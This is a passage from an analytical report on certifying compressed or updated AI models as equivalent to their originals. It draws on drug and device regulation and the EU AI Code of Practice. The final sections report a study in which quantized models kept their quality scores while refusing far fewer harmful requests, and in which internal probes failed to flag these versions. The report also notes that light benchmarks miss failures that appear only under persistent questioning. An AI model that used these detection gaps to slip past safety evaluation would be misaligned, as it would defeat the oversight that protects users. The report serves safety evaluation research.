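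Drug regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. Death rates in the streptokinase trials fell over time, so a margin fixed in percentage points would have become too generous. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the FDA set the margin as a ratio. Mortality could be at most 1.14 times that of the existing drug, and the trial ruled out a ratio above 1.104. The FDA generally sets stricter margins when failure is irreversible.

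A margin set as a ratio also makes more sense for dangerous answers, but it requires a much larger test. To rule out a doubling from 1 in 10,000, the margin has to be 0.01 percentage points. If the two versions fail on different prompts, churn is about 0.02%, and the formula gives roughly 124,000 prompts. Only an increase matters here, so one test is enough and the 80% figure is correct. Ruling out a 10% increase would take about 12 million prompts. The grading would also have to be extremely accurate, because a judge that wrongly marks 1 safe answer in 1,000 as dangerous would produce ten false alarms for every real case.

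Developers can test fewer prompts if they choose ones that are much more likely to cause failures, as specialists do. The margin then applies to those prompts, and someone still has to argue that they represent the dangerous conversations users will have. For a grave enough harm, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the acceptable increase in the failure rate may be close to zero. The required number of prompts grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, so developers would need something other than an equivalence test to argue that the model is safe.

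### What compression claims report

Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one test or part of a test. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. Median churn was 12%, about five times the median accuracy change of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were equal, but in 128 of these the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question section of MMLU, 34 answers went from right to wrong after compression and 34 went from wrong to right.

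The factor of five is partly a result of small tests. When flips are balanced, they cancel more completely as a test gets longer, so the same 12% churn on 1,000 items would typically leave a net change of about 0.7 points, and the factor would be about 16. The more useful finding is how seldom the published results could settle anything. At a margin of 2 points, about 7% of the comparisons demonstrated equivalence and 23% showed a significant difference. Around 71% did neither. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a few differences were both significant and smaller than the margin.)

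Newer compressions change the models less. In one vendor's published comparisons for Llama 3.1, median churn was 4.8%, compared with 13.7% for quantized versions of 2023-era models submitted to a public leaderboard. But more than three quarters of the vendor's comparisons showed neither equivalence nor a difference.

Singh also audited 17 claims, in research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, that a compressed model was as good as its original. One turned out not to meet the audit's rules. None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited a measured result. The item-by-item test results were not released for any of the 16, so readers could not calculate the churn.

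The claims may still be true, and most of the tests may have been large enough. Five claims came with too little information to assess. Ten of the other 11 were tested on enough items for a 2-point margin according to Singh's formula, and whether the eleventh was depends on how much churn one assumes. Requiring an 80% chance of passing both tests would raise the number of items needed for each claim by about 39%, which might change that count.

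The audit shows why a margin has to be fixed beforehand, since its result changed even though the models and tests stayed the same. Singh first found one claim with too few items. The count rose to five when he treated the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, and a later ruling on one claim reduced it to four. He eventually decided that a measured result is not a margin and returned to 2 points for every claim, which brought the count back to one.

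### When the same method gives different models

GPTQ and AWQ are two popular methods for quantizing a model. Both run the model on a sample of text, called a calibration sample, and use its behaviour on that text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compared the two methods at 4 bits by testing four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on MMLU and GSM8K. For each model, he drew five calibration samples from the same collection of text and gave both methods the same five.

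In five of the eight combinations of model and test, which method did better depended on the sample drawn. In one of those five, the two methods differed by an average of 0.58 points on GSM8K, but 17.7% of the items flipped between them. Certifying the two as equivalent within 2 points would take at least 2,730 items, and the test had 1,000.

Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where the average gap between the methods was too small to measure reliably with 1,000 items. The other two were on MMLU, where changing the calibration sample moved the scores much more than chance in the choice of questions would explain. Averaging over all five samples usually gave a more stable ranking. But a developer releases a single compressed model, and running GPTQ again with a new calibration sample produces a different one, so an equivalence certificate should identify the exact weights tested.

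### New patients and existing patients

A doctor choosing between two products for a new patient wants to know whether patients do equally well on both. A patient who is already stable on one product wants to know whether switching will change anything for them. Drug regulators call the first property prescribability and the second switchability. Two products can be perfectly interchangeable for new patients but not for existing ones.

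| | Exposure with the original | Exposure with the generic |
|---|---|---|
| Half of patients | 80 | 100 |
| Other half | 100 | 80 |

Both products have the same average and spread, so a new patient has the same prospects with either. But if patients switch from one to the other, half will get 25% more of the drug and the other half 20% less.

The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) described three standards. Average bioequivalence compares only average exposure. Population bioequivalence also compares how much exposure varies, and *Statistical issues in individual and population bioequivalence* links it to prescribability. Individual bioequivalence, the standard for switchability, tests whether the same person responds alike to both products. The products in the table would meet the first two standards but not the third.

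The drug industry's trade association objected to the new standards. *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence* called the goals "intuitively reasonable" but doubted that the FDA's proposal would achieve them or that achieving them was necessary. *Statistical issues in bioequivalance* (Senn, 2001) argued that regulators first had to clarify what bioequivalence trials were for, and that guidelines on individual bioequivalence might prove unnecessary. Average bioequivalence remained the usual standard for generic drugs.

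The case for an individual standard is stronger for language models, because flips show that individual results do change, and developers can measure flips easily. A new customer can test the compressed model on their own work before building anything around it. But an existing customer may have spent months adjusting prompts and software to the original, and can't tell from equal average accuracy whether these will still work.

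How much this matters depends on how varied the customer's questions are. Someone who asks 100 unrelated questions, with balanced churn of 14%, can expect about seven new mistakes and seven new correct answers, and the two counts will usually differ by no more than about four. A company whose software sends only one kind of question may get mostly new mistakes, while another gets mostly corrections. For existing customers, a developer should therefore report flips separately for each kind of task, and preferably release the individual results.

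### How small losses add up

Two things can each be equivalent to a third within a stated margin without being equivalent to each other. If a developer starts with a model that is 80% accurate and releases ten successive versions, each nearly 2 points less accurate than the one before, every version is within 2 points of its predecessor. But the tenth is almost 20 points below the original, at about 60%.

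A version that has lost nearly 2 points will rarely pass a well-run test with a 2-point margin. However, a version that has lost 1 point will pass about 80% of the time on a test of 8,656 items with churn typical of MMLU, and ten such losses in a row add up to 10 points. Random losses and gains would partly cancel, but a model may lose a little accuracy each time its developer makes it cheaper.

Small losses can also add up in medicine when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this "bio-creep" in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, citing Fleming (2008). They simulated software that diagnoses a disease, with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each update made one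 measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. Every update looked acceptable next to the one before it, but after two updates both measures had fallen by 1.25 points. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended well below their starting values.

Comparing every update with the original prevents this decline, but a model can still lose later improvements. If a model has improved from 80% to 90%, an update that scores 79% is still within 2 points of the original. In a second simulation, where updates first improved and then alternately worsened and recovered, this policy performed worst. Comparing each update with the latest version performed best there because it required less evidence for each approval than the policies Feng and colleagues recommend. Those policies compare each update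 with every version approved so far, which controlled the decline in the simulations without blocking many good updates.

Repeated testing raises the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence. If a developer tests 20 compressed versions of a model, each differing from the original by exactly the margin and each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% when the results are independent. A certificate should therefore include the number of versions the developer tried.

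In the opening example, the specialists tested the original model, so the company can rely on their results for a later version only if it compares that version with the original, however many versions came between. This is easier with models than with drugs, because the company can keep the original weights and run them again at any time. It should rerun them whenever it changes the test. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods for controlling bio-creep work only if the data keep coming from the same population. If users start asking different questions, the original's score from two years ago is no longer a fair comparison for a version tested today.

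## Approval by similarity to a reference, for drugs, devices and AI models

Most generic drugs are small molecules that a chemist can copy exactly, so regulators mainly need to know that the copy reaches the blood as the original does. Biological drugs are harder to copy because they are usually large proteins, such as antibodies against cancer, made by living cells. Even the original manufacturer's batches differ slightly. A company that wants to sell its own version, called a biosimilar, has to persuade regulators that the biosimilar will work as well as the original despite small differences between them.

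Companies used to show biosimilarity partly with a comparative efficacy study, in which some patients get the biosimilar and others the original. Regulators in the United States and Europe now want to drop that study for most biosimilars and rely on laboratory comparisons plus a smaller study in people. Their reasons make a strong case for certifying a product by its measured properties, even though the change appears to replace a measurement of the outcome that matters with a surrogate.

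### Why a laboratory can beat a clinical trial

The FDA argues in a Federal Register notice (2025) that laboratory comparison is generally more sensitive than an efficacy trial to differences between two products. Suppose, for example, that the share of patients who respond to a drug is D / (D + 1), where D is the dose as a multiple of the dose at which half of them respond. At the usual dose, D = 4, so 80% respond. A biosimilar that is 10% less potent acts like a dose of 3.6, so 78.3% respond. A trial would need about 8,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If a laboratory test of potency has a random error of 5% per run, six runs on each product would usually detect the 10% difference in potency.

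A difference too small for a trial to detect is often too small to matter for the average patient. The example also holds only if the laboratory is measuring the right thing, because a potency test cannot detect a harm unrelated to potency.

The EMA answers this second worry in its *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026). A drug acts by binding to targets in the body, and its structure determines what it binds to and how strongly, so two proteins with the same structure should have the same effects.

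This makes a drug's structure a different kind of surrogate from blood pressure, which is only one of a treatment's many effects. Structure comes before all the effects. Every way a protein can help or harm a patient starts from the protein itself, so a complete description of it would cover them all, and d in the rough equation would be zero. No laboratory has a complete description, and the regulators' conditions mostly concern how close to one a company has to get.

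Biosimilars also have a track record, with many products for which ΔS was about zero and ΔT was then measured. According to the EMA, their efficacy trials have generally not added pivotal information to the laboratory comparison. A similar record would be useful to a developer whose AI model has unchanged test scores. But the biosimilar record is weaker evidence than it appears, because the EMA also describes these trials as insensitive. They would have detected a large loss of efficacy, but not a small one or a rare harm.

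The trials are also expensive and slow for what they reveal. The FDA estimates that they add one to three years and $24 million on average, according to Big Molecule Watch's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025). The agency had approved only 76 biosimilars in 15 years. If the trials seldom change approval decisions, they mainly keep cheaper drugs off the market.

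### What a company has to show instead

The FDA set out its proposal in October 2025, in a draft titled *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025). As Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars*, a company may be able to skip the efficacy trial under three conditions:

1. Both products come from clonal cell lines (each grown from a single cell), are highly purified, and can be well characterised in the laboratory.
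2. Scientists generally understand how the reference product's measurable attributes relate to its efficacy, and the company's tests can measure those attributes.
3. A study comparing levels of the two drugs in people over time is feasible and clinically relevant.

The company also has to assess whether its product provokes an immune response.

These conditions fit the two-premise argument closely. Good characterisation lets a company show that S is the same in both products. Knowing how the attributes relate to efficacy gives reason to believe that nothing else matters once S is known. The study in people checks how the body absorbs and clears the drug, which laboratory tests can't fully predict. A drug that acts locally, such as one injected into the eye, may barely reach the blood, so the FDA may still want an efficacy trial.

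According to the EMA's paper, a company buys at least 10 batches of the original, and often 15 to 30, and compares them with at least six of its own. For each attribute it calculates a similarity range, usually the original's mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, with a smaller multiple for more critical attributes. If potency averages 100 across the original's batches with a standard deviation of 3, and the multiple is 2, the biosimilar's batches have to fall between 94 and 106.

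The range of variation between the original drug's batches is a neat choice of margin, because patients have already been taking batches from across it. But a biosimilar whose batches all came out at 105 would pass, even though its users would get a slightly stronger drug on average than users of the original. The EMA assumes that differences within the range don't matter clinically, which is plausible for most attributes.

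A company can't easily justify a difference that falls outside the range. The EMA generally accepts no supporting data for a confirmed difference in the most critical attributes, and a difference in the protein's amino acid sequence contradicts the concept of a biosimilar. When a sensitive test finds a difference, a company typically can't dismiss it with results from a less sensitive test. It also can't use clinical data to justify a substantial difference found in the laboratory.

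Some antibodies work partly by recruiting immune cells to kill target cells. How well they do this depends on the sugars attached to them, especially on how many of the antibodies lack a sugar called fucose. If a proposed biosimilar's sugars differ from the original's, the company has to measure its binding to several immune receptors and test how well it kills target cells, usually in more than one way. If the killing clearly differs from the original's, the EMA may refuse to treat the product as a biosimilar.

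The agency won't waive the efficacy trial when sensitive tests don't exist or nobody understands how the drug works. It expects that this currently applies to many treatments made of living cells.

### Objections, and where the policy stands

*Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA received 23 comments on its draft. Biosimilar makers wanted the agency to go further and make laboratory comparison the default, with an efficacy trial only when it would answer a specific open question. PhRMA, the trade association for makers of original drugs, objected that the FDA's experience comes from a limited set of proteins, such as well-characterised antibodies, and might not apply to antibodies that bind several targets at once or carry a toxic drug into a tumour. It also wanted to keep efficacy trials for products whose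 mechanism is poorly understood.

Both sides have money at stake, but PhRMA makes a good point about experience. As with fluoride, a record built on one class of products may not hold for the next. The point about mechanisms is less of a disagreement, because the FDA's second condition already excludes drugs whose attributes nobody can relate to efficacy.

FDA Law Blog's *The Tests They Are A-Changing* (2025) points out that the draft gives little help in judging whether a particular laboratory comparison will be enough. Commenters on the European proposal asked for explicit criteria or decision trees, according to the EMA's *Outcome of the Public Consultation* (2026). The final European paper has clearer prerequisites and more examples, but a company must still justify its own list of attributes and the width of each range.

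The EMA adopted its paper in March 2026, but the FDA's page still listed its guidance as a draft that month, although Commissioner Marty Makary had expected a final version within three to six months. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements* that the FDA also withdrew its 2015 guidance on the subject in March because it no longer reflected the agency's thinking. 안 (2026) describes the agency as still moving towards requiring efficacy trials only where they are scientifically necessary, in *美, 바이오시밀러 '비교임상' 부담 낮춘다*, a Korean news report on a talk by an FDA official in August.

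The FDA has also proposed to stop recommending that at least one study of drug levels compare the biosimilar directly with the original sold in the United States. A company could instead use a version of the original approved abroad, if it can justify this scientifically. Makary estimates that the changes could halve the cost of these studies, which average $40 million. But the biosimilar would then be compared with the American original only indirectly, through the foreign version, and small differences at each step can add up.

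### When a manufacturer changes its own drug

Makers of original biological drugs have relied on laboratory comparison for decades. When they move factories, change equipment or replace ingredients, they compare the product before and after under ICH guideline Q5E, because a new efficacy trial each time would be impractical. The guideline allows small differences that can be predicted from existing knowledge to be harmless. As the EMA quotes it, harm includes any effect on immunogenicity, a drug's tendency to provoke an immune response.

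Since the 1990s, manufacturers have used this approach for very large changes, including replacing the master cell bank (the frozen stock of cells from which all production starts) and changing the kind of cell that makes the protein. The EMA considers these changes scientifically comparable to developing a biosimilar.

Someone taking a well-known biological drug today may be getting a product that differs from the one in the original trials about as much as a biosimilar would. Anyone who trusts the current product on laboratory evidence therefore needs a reason not to trust the biosimilar on the same basis. One possible reason is that the original manufacturer has its full production history, while a competitor has to work backwards from batches it buys. AI companies have the manufacturer's advantage when they compress their own models, but not when they compare a model with another company's.

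### Eprex

The best-known case of such a change going wrong is Eprex, a brand of epoetin alfa sold outside the United States. Epoetin is a copy of the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to make red blood cells, and people with kidney failure take it because their kidneys no longer make enough of the hormone. Until 1998 the manufacturer stabilised Eprex with albumin, a protein from human blood. European regulators worried that blood products might transmit disease, so the company replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a common detergent-like additive, without intending to change the epoetin itself.

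Some patients then began to make antibodies against the drug. The antibodies also blocked whatever natural hormone these patients still had, and their marrow almost stopped producing red cells. People with this condition, pure red-cell aplasia, need regular transfusions. Bennett and colleagues (2004), in *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy*, counted 175 reported cases with Eprex between January 1998 and April 2004, against 11 with a competing European product and 5 with the American brand of epoetin alfa. They estimated these rates for 2001 to 2003:

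| Product | Cases per 100,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| Eprex without albumin | 18 |
| Eprex with albumin | 6 |
| NeoRecormon (European competitor) | 1 |
| Epogen (American brand) | 0.2 |

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The manufacturer's scientists thought that polysorbate 80 drew chemicals out of the syringes' uncoated rubber stoppers, and that these chemicals provoked the immune system. Other researchers doubted that the amounts were large enough. They suspected that the new formula was less stable, so that epoetin clumped together when syringes got warm or were shaken, or that polysorbate gathered the protein into clusters that the immune system reacted to as if they were a virus. How the drug was injected also mattered, since nearly all the cases followed injections under the skin rather than into a vein.

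The fix addressed several of the suspected causes. The manufacturer coated the stoppers, regulators told doctors to give Eprex to kidney patients only into a vein, and pharmacies and clinics handled it more carefully. Bennett and colleagues found that the rate fell by 83% after the new procedures for storage, handling and administration. Because the measures overlapped, it's unclear which of them caused the fall.

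This episode is consistent with the principle that structure determines function, as long as "structure" covers everything in the syringe. A laboratory could have confirmed that the epoetin was unchanged and still missed a contaminant from the stopper or a few clumped molecules. Similarly, certifying only a language model's weights would leave out the software around them, such as the instructions the model receives before each conversation or the tools it can use.

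An efficacy trial would probably have missed this problem, so the case doesn't show that regulators should bring such trials back. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, a trial that gave the new version to 600 people for a year would have had about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. For a 95% chance, it would have needed nearly 17,000 patient-years, which was not realistic before release. Doctors found the problem because they reported unusual illnesses after release, and because the condition is so rare that a handful of cases stood out. A more common illness with the same number of additional cases might have gone unnoticed.

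### The untested dose of bupropion

The next case involved a simpler error and an ordinary small-molecule drug, the antidepressant bupropion. Wellbutrin XL is a tablet that releases bupropion slowly over a day. In 2006 the FDA approved a generic, Budeprion XL, in 150 mg and 300 mg strengths, though the company had tested only the 150 mg tablet in volunteers. High doses of bupropion can cause seizures, so the FDA preferred not to expose healthy people to 300 mg. It accepted the larger tablet because the two strengths had similar proportions of ingredients and dissolved in similar ways.

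Patients who switched to the 300 mg generic soon complained that their depression had returned or that they had new side effects. The FDA reviewed the complaints in 2008 and concluded that the generic was equivalent. It suggested that the relapses reflected the natural course of depression, which often returns. This was a reasonable reading of ambiguous evidence, but nobody had compared the generic with the brand-name drug at 300 mg.

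The FDA eventually ran its own study of the 300 mg tablet in 24 volunteers. In 2012 it reported that the generic's peak concentration averaged about 75% of the original's and total exposure about 86%. Both confidence intervals extended below the usual limit of 80%, and the company withdrew the tablet. The FDA then asked the makers of four other 300 mg generics, which it had approved by the same extrapolation, to test them; three passed and one failed.

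So the extrapolation was wrong for two of the five products. Five products are far too few to estimate a general failure rate, but these failures show that a class of changes can be too broad even when its members look nearly identical. Here the class contained two strengths of one company's tablet. A developer who tests a compressed 8-billion-weight model and assumes the same method is harmless at 70 billion weights is making a bolder extrapolation.

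### Medical devices and their predicates

The United States lets companies sell many medical devices without clinical trials if they show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, called a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Some predicates date from before the device law of 1976, and their makers never had to prove that they were safe.

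DePuy's ASR XL hip, in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup, reached the American market this way without a clinical trial. Metal particles from the joint damaged the surrounding tissue in many patients. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the hip's predicates, and their predicates in turn, and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades. In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips, with evidence that the device itself is safe.

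Approval by similarity is much stricter for biosimilars. Their makers must compare the product with one that went through its own clinical trials, and they need some understanding of why the measured attributes matter. Without both, a new product can inherit an old, untested assumption of safety.

### How the EU lets AI models inherit a safety assessment

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has two rules under which a model can benefit from earlier safety work.

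One rule covers changes to a model that its developer has already assessed. Before releasing a model, the developer must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the developer later has to repeat this process, it can keep the parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". Between full assessments, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points such as a certain amount of additional training. It assesses the model more deeply if those results, its monitoring or a serious incident give it reason to.

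The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later development of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so this rule would normally apply to the company from the opening example. If the results of the light tests are unchanged and nothing else raises concern, the company has no obvious trigger for further testing. This approach is sensible only if the light tests would detect the changes that matter. The chapter leaves the developer to choose and justify the trigger points.

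Under the other rule, in Appendix 2, a model can benefit from the assessment of a safe reference model if it is "similarly safe or safer". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains the rule with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. A company that trained Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together could demonstrate the safety of Opus, the largest, and apply similar protections to Sonnet.

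A safe reference model must either have completed the full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The second option looks uncomfortably like the pre-1976 predicates for medical devices. But the developer must also know enough about the reference's design, abilities and protections, and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies will typically have this information only about their own models, so most comparisons will stay within one company.

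For each systemic risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions.

**The developer foresees no materially different risk scenario.** A scenario is an account of how harm could come about. For example, someone might use a full-sized model on the company's website to plan a cyberattack, and the company can watch for misuse there. A compressed version that runs on a laptop could help plan the same attack with nobody watching, and a careful developer would count that as a different scenario even if the two models gave identical answers. This condition covers risks that no benchmark measures, but only if the developer thinks of them. The scientists who changed the stabiliser in Eprex didn't foresee how the change could cause harm.

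**The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks.** The appendix allows for a negligible margin of error and for minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. Ruling out higher scores makes sense for a test of dangerous knowledge, since a model that knows less about making pathogens can usually give less help. But compression can also weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a compressed model's score on a biology test falls from 70% to 68%, while the share of dangerous requests it refuses under persistent questioning falls from 98% to 80%. It would meet the condition, but a malicious user would get far more help from it than from the reference.

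One condition is that there is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk. The condition covers differences in design, abilities, tendencies and protections, so a developer who knew about the weaker refusals could not use the rule. But a developer who hasn't tested refusals under persistent questioning has no known difference to report. The appendix reduces this problem by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement error, but it gives no figure for the margin.

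The rule is also right to make developers argue their case separately for each risk, so a model can be similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. It also sets a sensible deadline if the reference loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious problem. The developer then has six months to find another reference or meet the full requirements, whereas a medical device can stay on the market long after its predicate has failed.

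### What the developer no longer has to do

The most important exemption lets developers release a model without the usual independent evaluation of any risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. They also don't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk they have identified, they can skip the report updates that the Code otherwise requires at least every six months for their most capable models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers don't have to publish a summary of the safety report for such a model.

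The developer still has to evaluate the model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable, send the AI Office a report, and watch for serious incidents, so this is much less than a full exemption. But it would let the company in the opening example avoid paying the specialists again if its new model counted as a different one.

Biosimilar regulators drop the efficacy trial because they consider it less sensitive than the laboratory comparison that remains. The EMA would be unlikely to accept a quick, insensitive test as grounds for skipping a more sensitive one. In contrast, the Code drops the work of outside experts partly on the basis of benchmarks that are light-weight by design. Those benchmarks can detect a small change in average knowledge better than a few specialists could, but they are much worse at finding a failure that appears only after twenty turns of determined questioning.

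The rule can reasonably be defended because skilled outside evaluators are scarce, and testing a slightly weaker copy of an assessed model leaves them less time for new and more capable ones. The Code also has a general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. For a smaller model trained in the same way, with the same protections and clearly lower abilities, the exemption is probably right most of the time. The AI Office could find out how often by having outside experts test a random sample of exempted models.

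### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A program that reads chest X-rays may improve when its maker retrains it on new images, but each significant change used to require another application to the FDA. Under the agency's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the FDA can authorise a plan for future updates along with the device. The maker can then release the updates covered by the plan without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

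StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications names the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

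The maker of a program that detects collapsed lungs might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require a test on at least 2,000 images that the developers kept out of training, each with a diagnosis confirmed by several radiologists, with lower confidence limits above 90% for both sensitivity and specificity. (These figures are invented.) The maker can release the updated program under the plan if it passes, but not if it fails. Using the program to detect lung cancer instead would fall outside the plan, and the maker would have to apply to the FDA again.

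The maker sets both the class of changes and the margin before seeing any results, and someone with no stake in the outcome reviews them. The rules also guard against gradual decline. A company that wants to use the updated program as a predicate for a new device must compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan.

### How far the biosimilar conditions carry over

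This table sets the EU rule for similarly safe models and the FDA's change control plans against what biosimilar makers have to show.

| Biosimilar makers need | EU rule for similarly safe models | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| A well-characterised product | Developer knows the weights exactly but samples only some behaviour | The same, but for software with a narrow task |
| A known link between measurements and outcome | Benchmarks, plus the developer's judgement about risk scenarios | Test cases with confirmed diagnoses, close to the outcome itself |
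| A study in people | No study required before release, but monitoring afterwards | Depends on the device and the plan |
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Safety margin required, with no figure | Criteria in a plan that the FDA reviews |

Language models meet the first condition well, at least in principle. A developer can list every weight in both versions and calculate every difference exactly, which no chemist can do for all the molecules in a vial. The weights, like a protein's structure, come before all of the model's effects in the causal chain, so two copies with the same weights, software and settings will behave alike, as identical proteins do.

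Similarity becomes hard to judge once a model's weights change. Pharmacologists often know which part of an antibody binds its target and which sugars affect its function, so they can tell whether a small difference is harmless or disqualifying. Nobody can yet tell from the billions of rounding errors in a quantized model whether it will resist a persuasive user as well as the original did. The model's structure is known, but the relation between its structure and function is not. When this is true of a drug, the EMA may refuse to waive the trial.

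Developers use benchmarks to fill this gap, but benchmark scores are effects of the weights, just as a change in blood pressure is an effect of a drug. A change to the weights can alter other behaviour and leave the scores the same. The biosimilar argument therefore supports relying on matching scores much less than the resemblance between the two cases suggests. The argument would be stronger if researchers could show, for a particular kind of compression, which measurable features of a model control its refusals and that the tests detect any change in those features.

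Similarity ranges are also hard to transfer to AI models. The range for a biosimilar comes from many batches of the original drug, all of which patients have used. An AI developer usually has only one released set of weights. The developer can measure how much the model's answers vary between runs, but this doesn't show how much the weights can vary without affecting safety.

Change control plans fare better than the EU rule mainly because the devices they cover do less. If the software's task is to detect collapsed lungs, testing it on a good set of confirmed cases measures most of what it is for. But a doctor may come to rely on it too much, and testing on stored images won't reveal that. The list of outcomes for a general-purpose model is open-ended, so no plan could cover them all.

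A developer could still write a useful plan for one kind of change and a few outcomes. The plan might cover compression to 4 bits by a named method, for a given family of models, and set a non-inferiority margin for each exam. For dangerous requests, it could require specialists to test both versions for a few days, and limit how many more requests the compressed version may help with than the original. Any version that exceeded the limit, and some that passed, would go through the full testing, which takes weeks. An outside body would need to approve the plan before the developer saw any results, as the FDA does for X-ray software.

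## What changes unmeasured when models are compressed, distilled or fine-tuned

To write such a plan, a developer needs to know which properties a given kind of change tends to disturb. Researchers have started to find out by modifying models, checking which measurements stayed about the same, and then measuring other properties. Most used small open models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the biggest models.

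### Compressed models that write well but refuse less

Developers often test a compressed model's quality first and check its safety only if quality has dropped. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests this shortcut on 51 model-format combinations drawn from six models. Most use GGUF, a format popular on personal computers that stores weights at between about 2 and 16 bits each. Another 11 are 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ.

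In nine of the 45 compressed versions, quality improved or fell by less than 2 points, while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by at least 12 points. Quality in this table is BERTScore, which measures how close in meaning a model's text is to a reference answer.

| Model | Compression | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
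| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who used the shortcut would probably have released all nine. Testing safety directly would have taken little computing time. The tests for all 51 versions took about 35 hours on GPUs, or around 40 minutes each.

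Milder GGUF compression did much less damage. At 4 bits or more, refusals changed by at most 2.7 points, as graded by a language model. But 4-bit compression changed refusals by up to 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. So a certificate for "4-bit compression" is too broad and should also name the method.

The largest losses may not all come from compression, though. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ ones. Rounding a model's weights seldom improves its writing by 8 points, so something else may have changed in the smallest Llama model, such as how the software formats prompts. People who ran that version with that software would still have had a model that refused far less, but the 12 to 23 point losses in the 3B and 7B models are probably a better guide to what compression does. None of the models was larger than the 7-billion-weight class, so the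 audit provides little evidence about models with 70 billion weights or more.

### Why quality scores and internal probes didn't help

Kadadekar also checked whether quality and safety move together as a model is compressed further. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality metric with a safety metric, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. For example, higher BERTScore went with more refusals in three models and with fewer in the other three.

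This result is weaker than it sounds because each correlation rests on only a handful of compressed versions, so its sign is partly luck. If a pairing had no real relationship, the correlations for six models would have mixed signs 31 times out of 32. The audit therefore gives no reason to think that better quality makes some models less safe. It does show that these quality scores don't meet the requirement for trial-level surrogacy, because we can't use them to predict refusals across models.

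Kadadekar tried four probes of model internals on 17 of the models, including the uncompressed originals, and none separated the dangerous versions from the rest. One probe used a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) that is associated with refusing. The direction barely moved in any compressed version, whether or not that version had stopped refusing, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97. In another probe, neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of the harmless versions.

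The wording of refusals was more informative. Dangerous versions tended to lose their stock opening phrases and start refusals in more varied ways. A score based on four such features flagged all nine cases and a borderline tenth, while clearing 23 of the 45 compressed versions. But Kadadekar set the cutoffs using those same versions, so the score may do worse on new ones. Computing it also requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and a developer who has those can count the refusals instead.

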